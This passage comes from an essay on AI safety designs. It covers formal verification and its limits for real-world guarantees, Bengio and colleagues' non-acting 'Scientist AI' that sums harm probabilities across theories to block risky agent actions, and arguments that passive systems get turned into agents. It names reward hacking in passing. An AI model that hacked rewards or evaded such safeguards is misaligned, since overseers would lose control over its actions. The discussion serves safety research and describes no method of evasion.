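This extends the idea of a shield from a grid to the real world. Developers could still find the system's behaviour by free search, but they would have to discard anything they couldn't prove safe, however well it seemed to work. In the paper, each part can be weaker or stronger. The world model, for example, can range from an informal one to one that people have checked thoroughly.

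Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof applies to the symbols in a model, and no model captures all of human biology or society, or includes complete data about their present state. For example, a proof might show that an insulin pump can never cause dangerously low blood sugar, given a model of how the body responds to insulin. If the model leaves out the effect of hard exercise, a patient who goes for a long run may still collapse, even though the proof is correct.

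AI's progress in mathematics has weakened a different objection, that nobody could produce the enormous proofs required. But it does little to answer Dickson's objection, because a kernel can't check whether a world model matches the world. The approach is most convincing where engineers already have reliable models, as they do for computer chips and some software, and least convincing for an assistant that advises millions of people.

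### A system that predicts but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions but has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. It would explore possible explanations instead of trying actions to see which ones earn a reward, so it would have no reward to hack.

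The system would keep several theories in play and weigh them by how well they fit the data. It could then serve as a safeguard for other AI agents by estimating

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose an agent proposes an action that is harmless under a theory with a 70 per cent probability and has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm under a rival theory with 30 per cent. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6 per cent. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, the safeguard blocks the action. A system that considered only the most likely theory would have seen no danger.

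The paper is a research plan, and such a system might not stay passive. Anyone could turn it into an agent by asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and rely on rules about how people may use the system. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that companies will keep building systems that act because they will be more useful than systems that only advise. He adds that agents can learn better because they choose what to try next.

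Silver and Sutton argue for learning from experience on the grounds that people replaced explanations based on spirits with Newton's mechanics by testing their ideas. If so, a system that never acts depends on someone else to run the experiments. A Scientist AI could suggest the most informative ones and leave people to decide which to carry out. People would then control which ideas are acted on, but work could move only as fast as they can review and run experiments. That limit matters little in fields where experiments already take months, but much more in programming, where an agent can test thousands of ideas in an hour.
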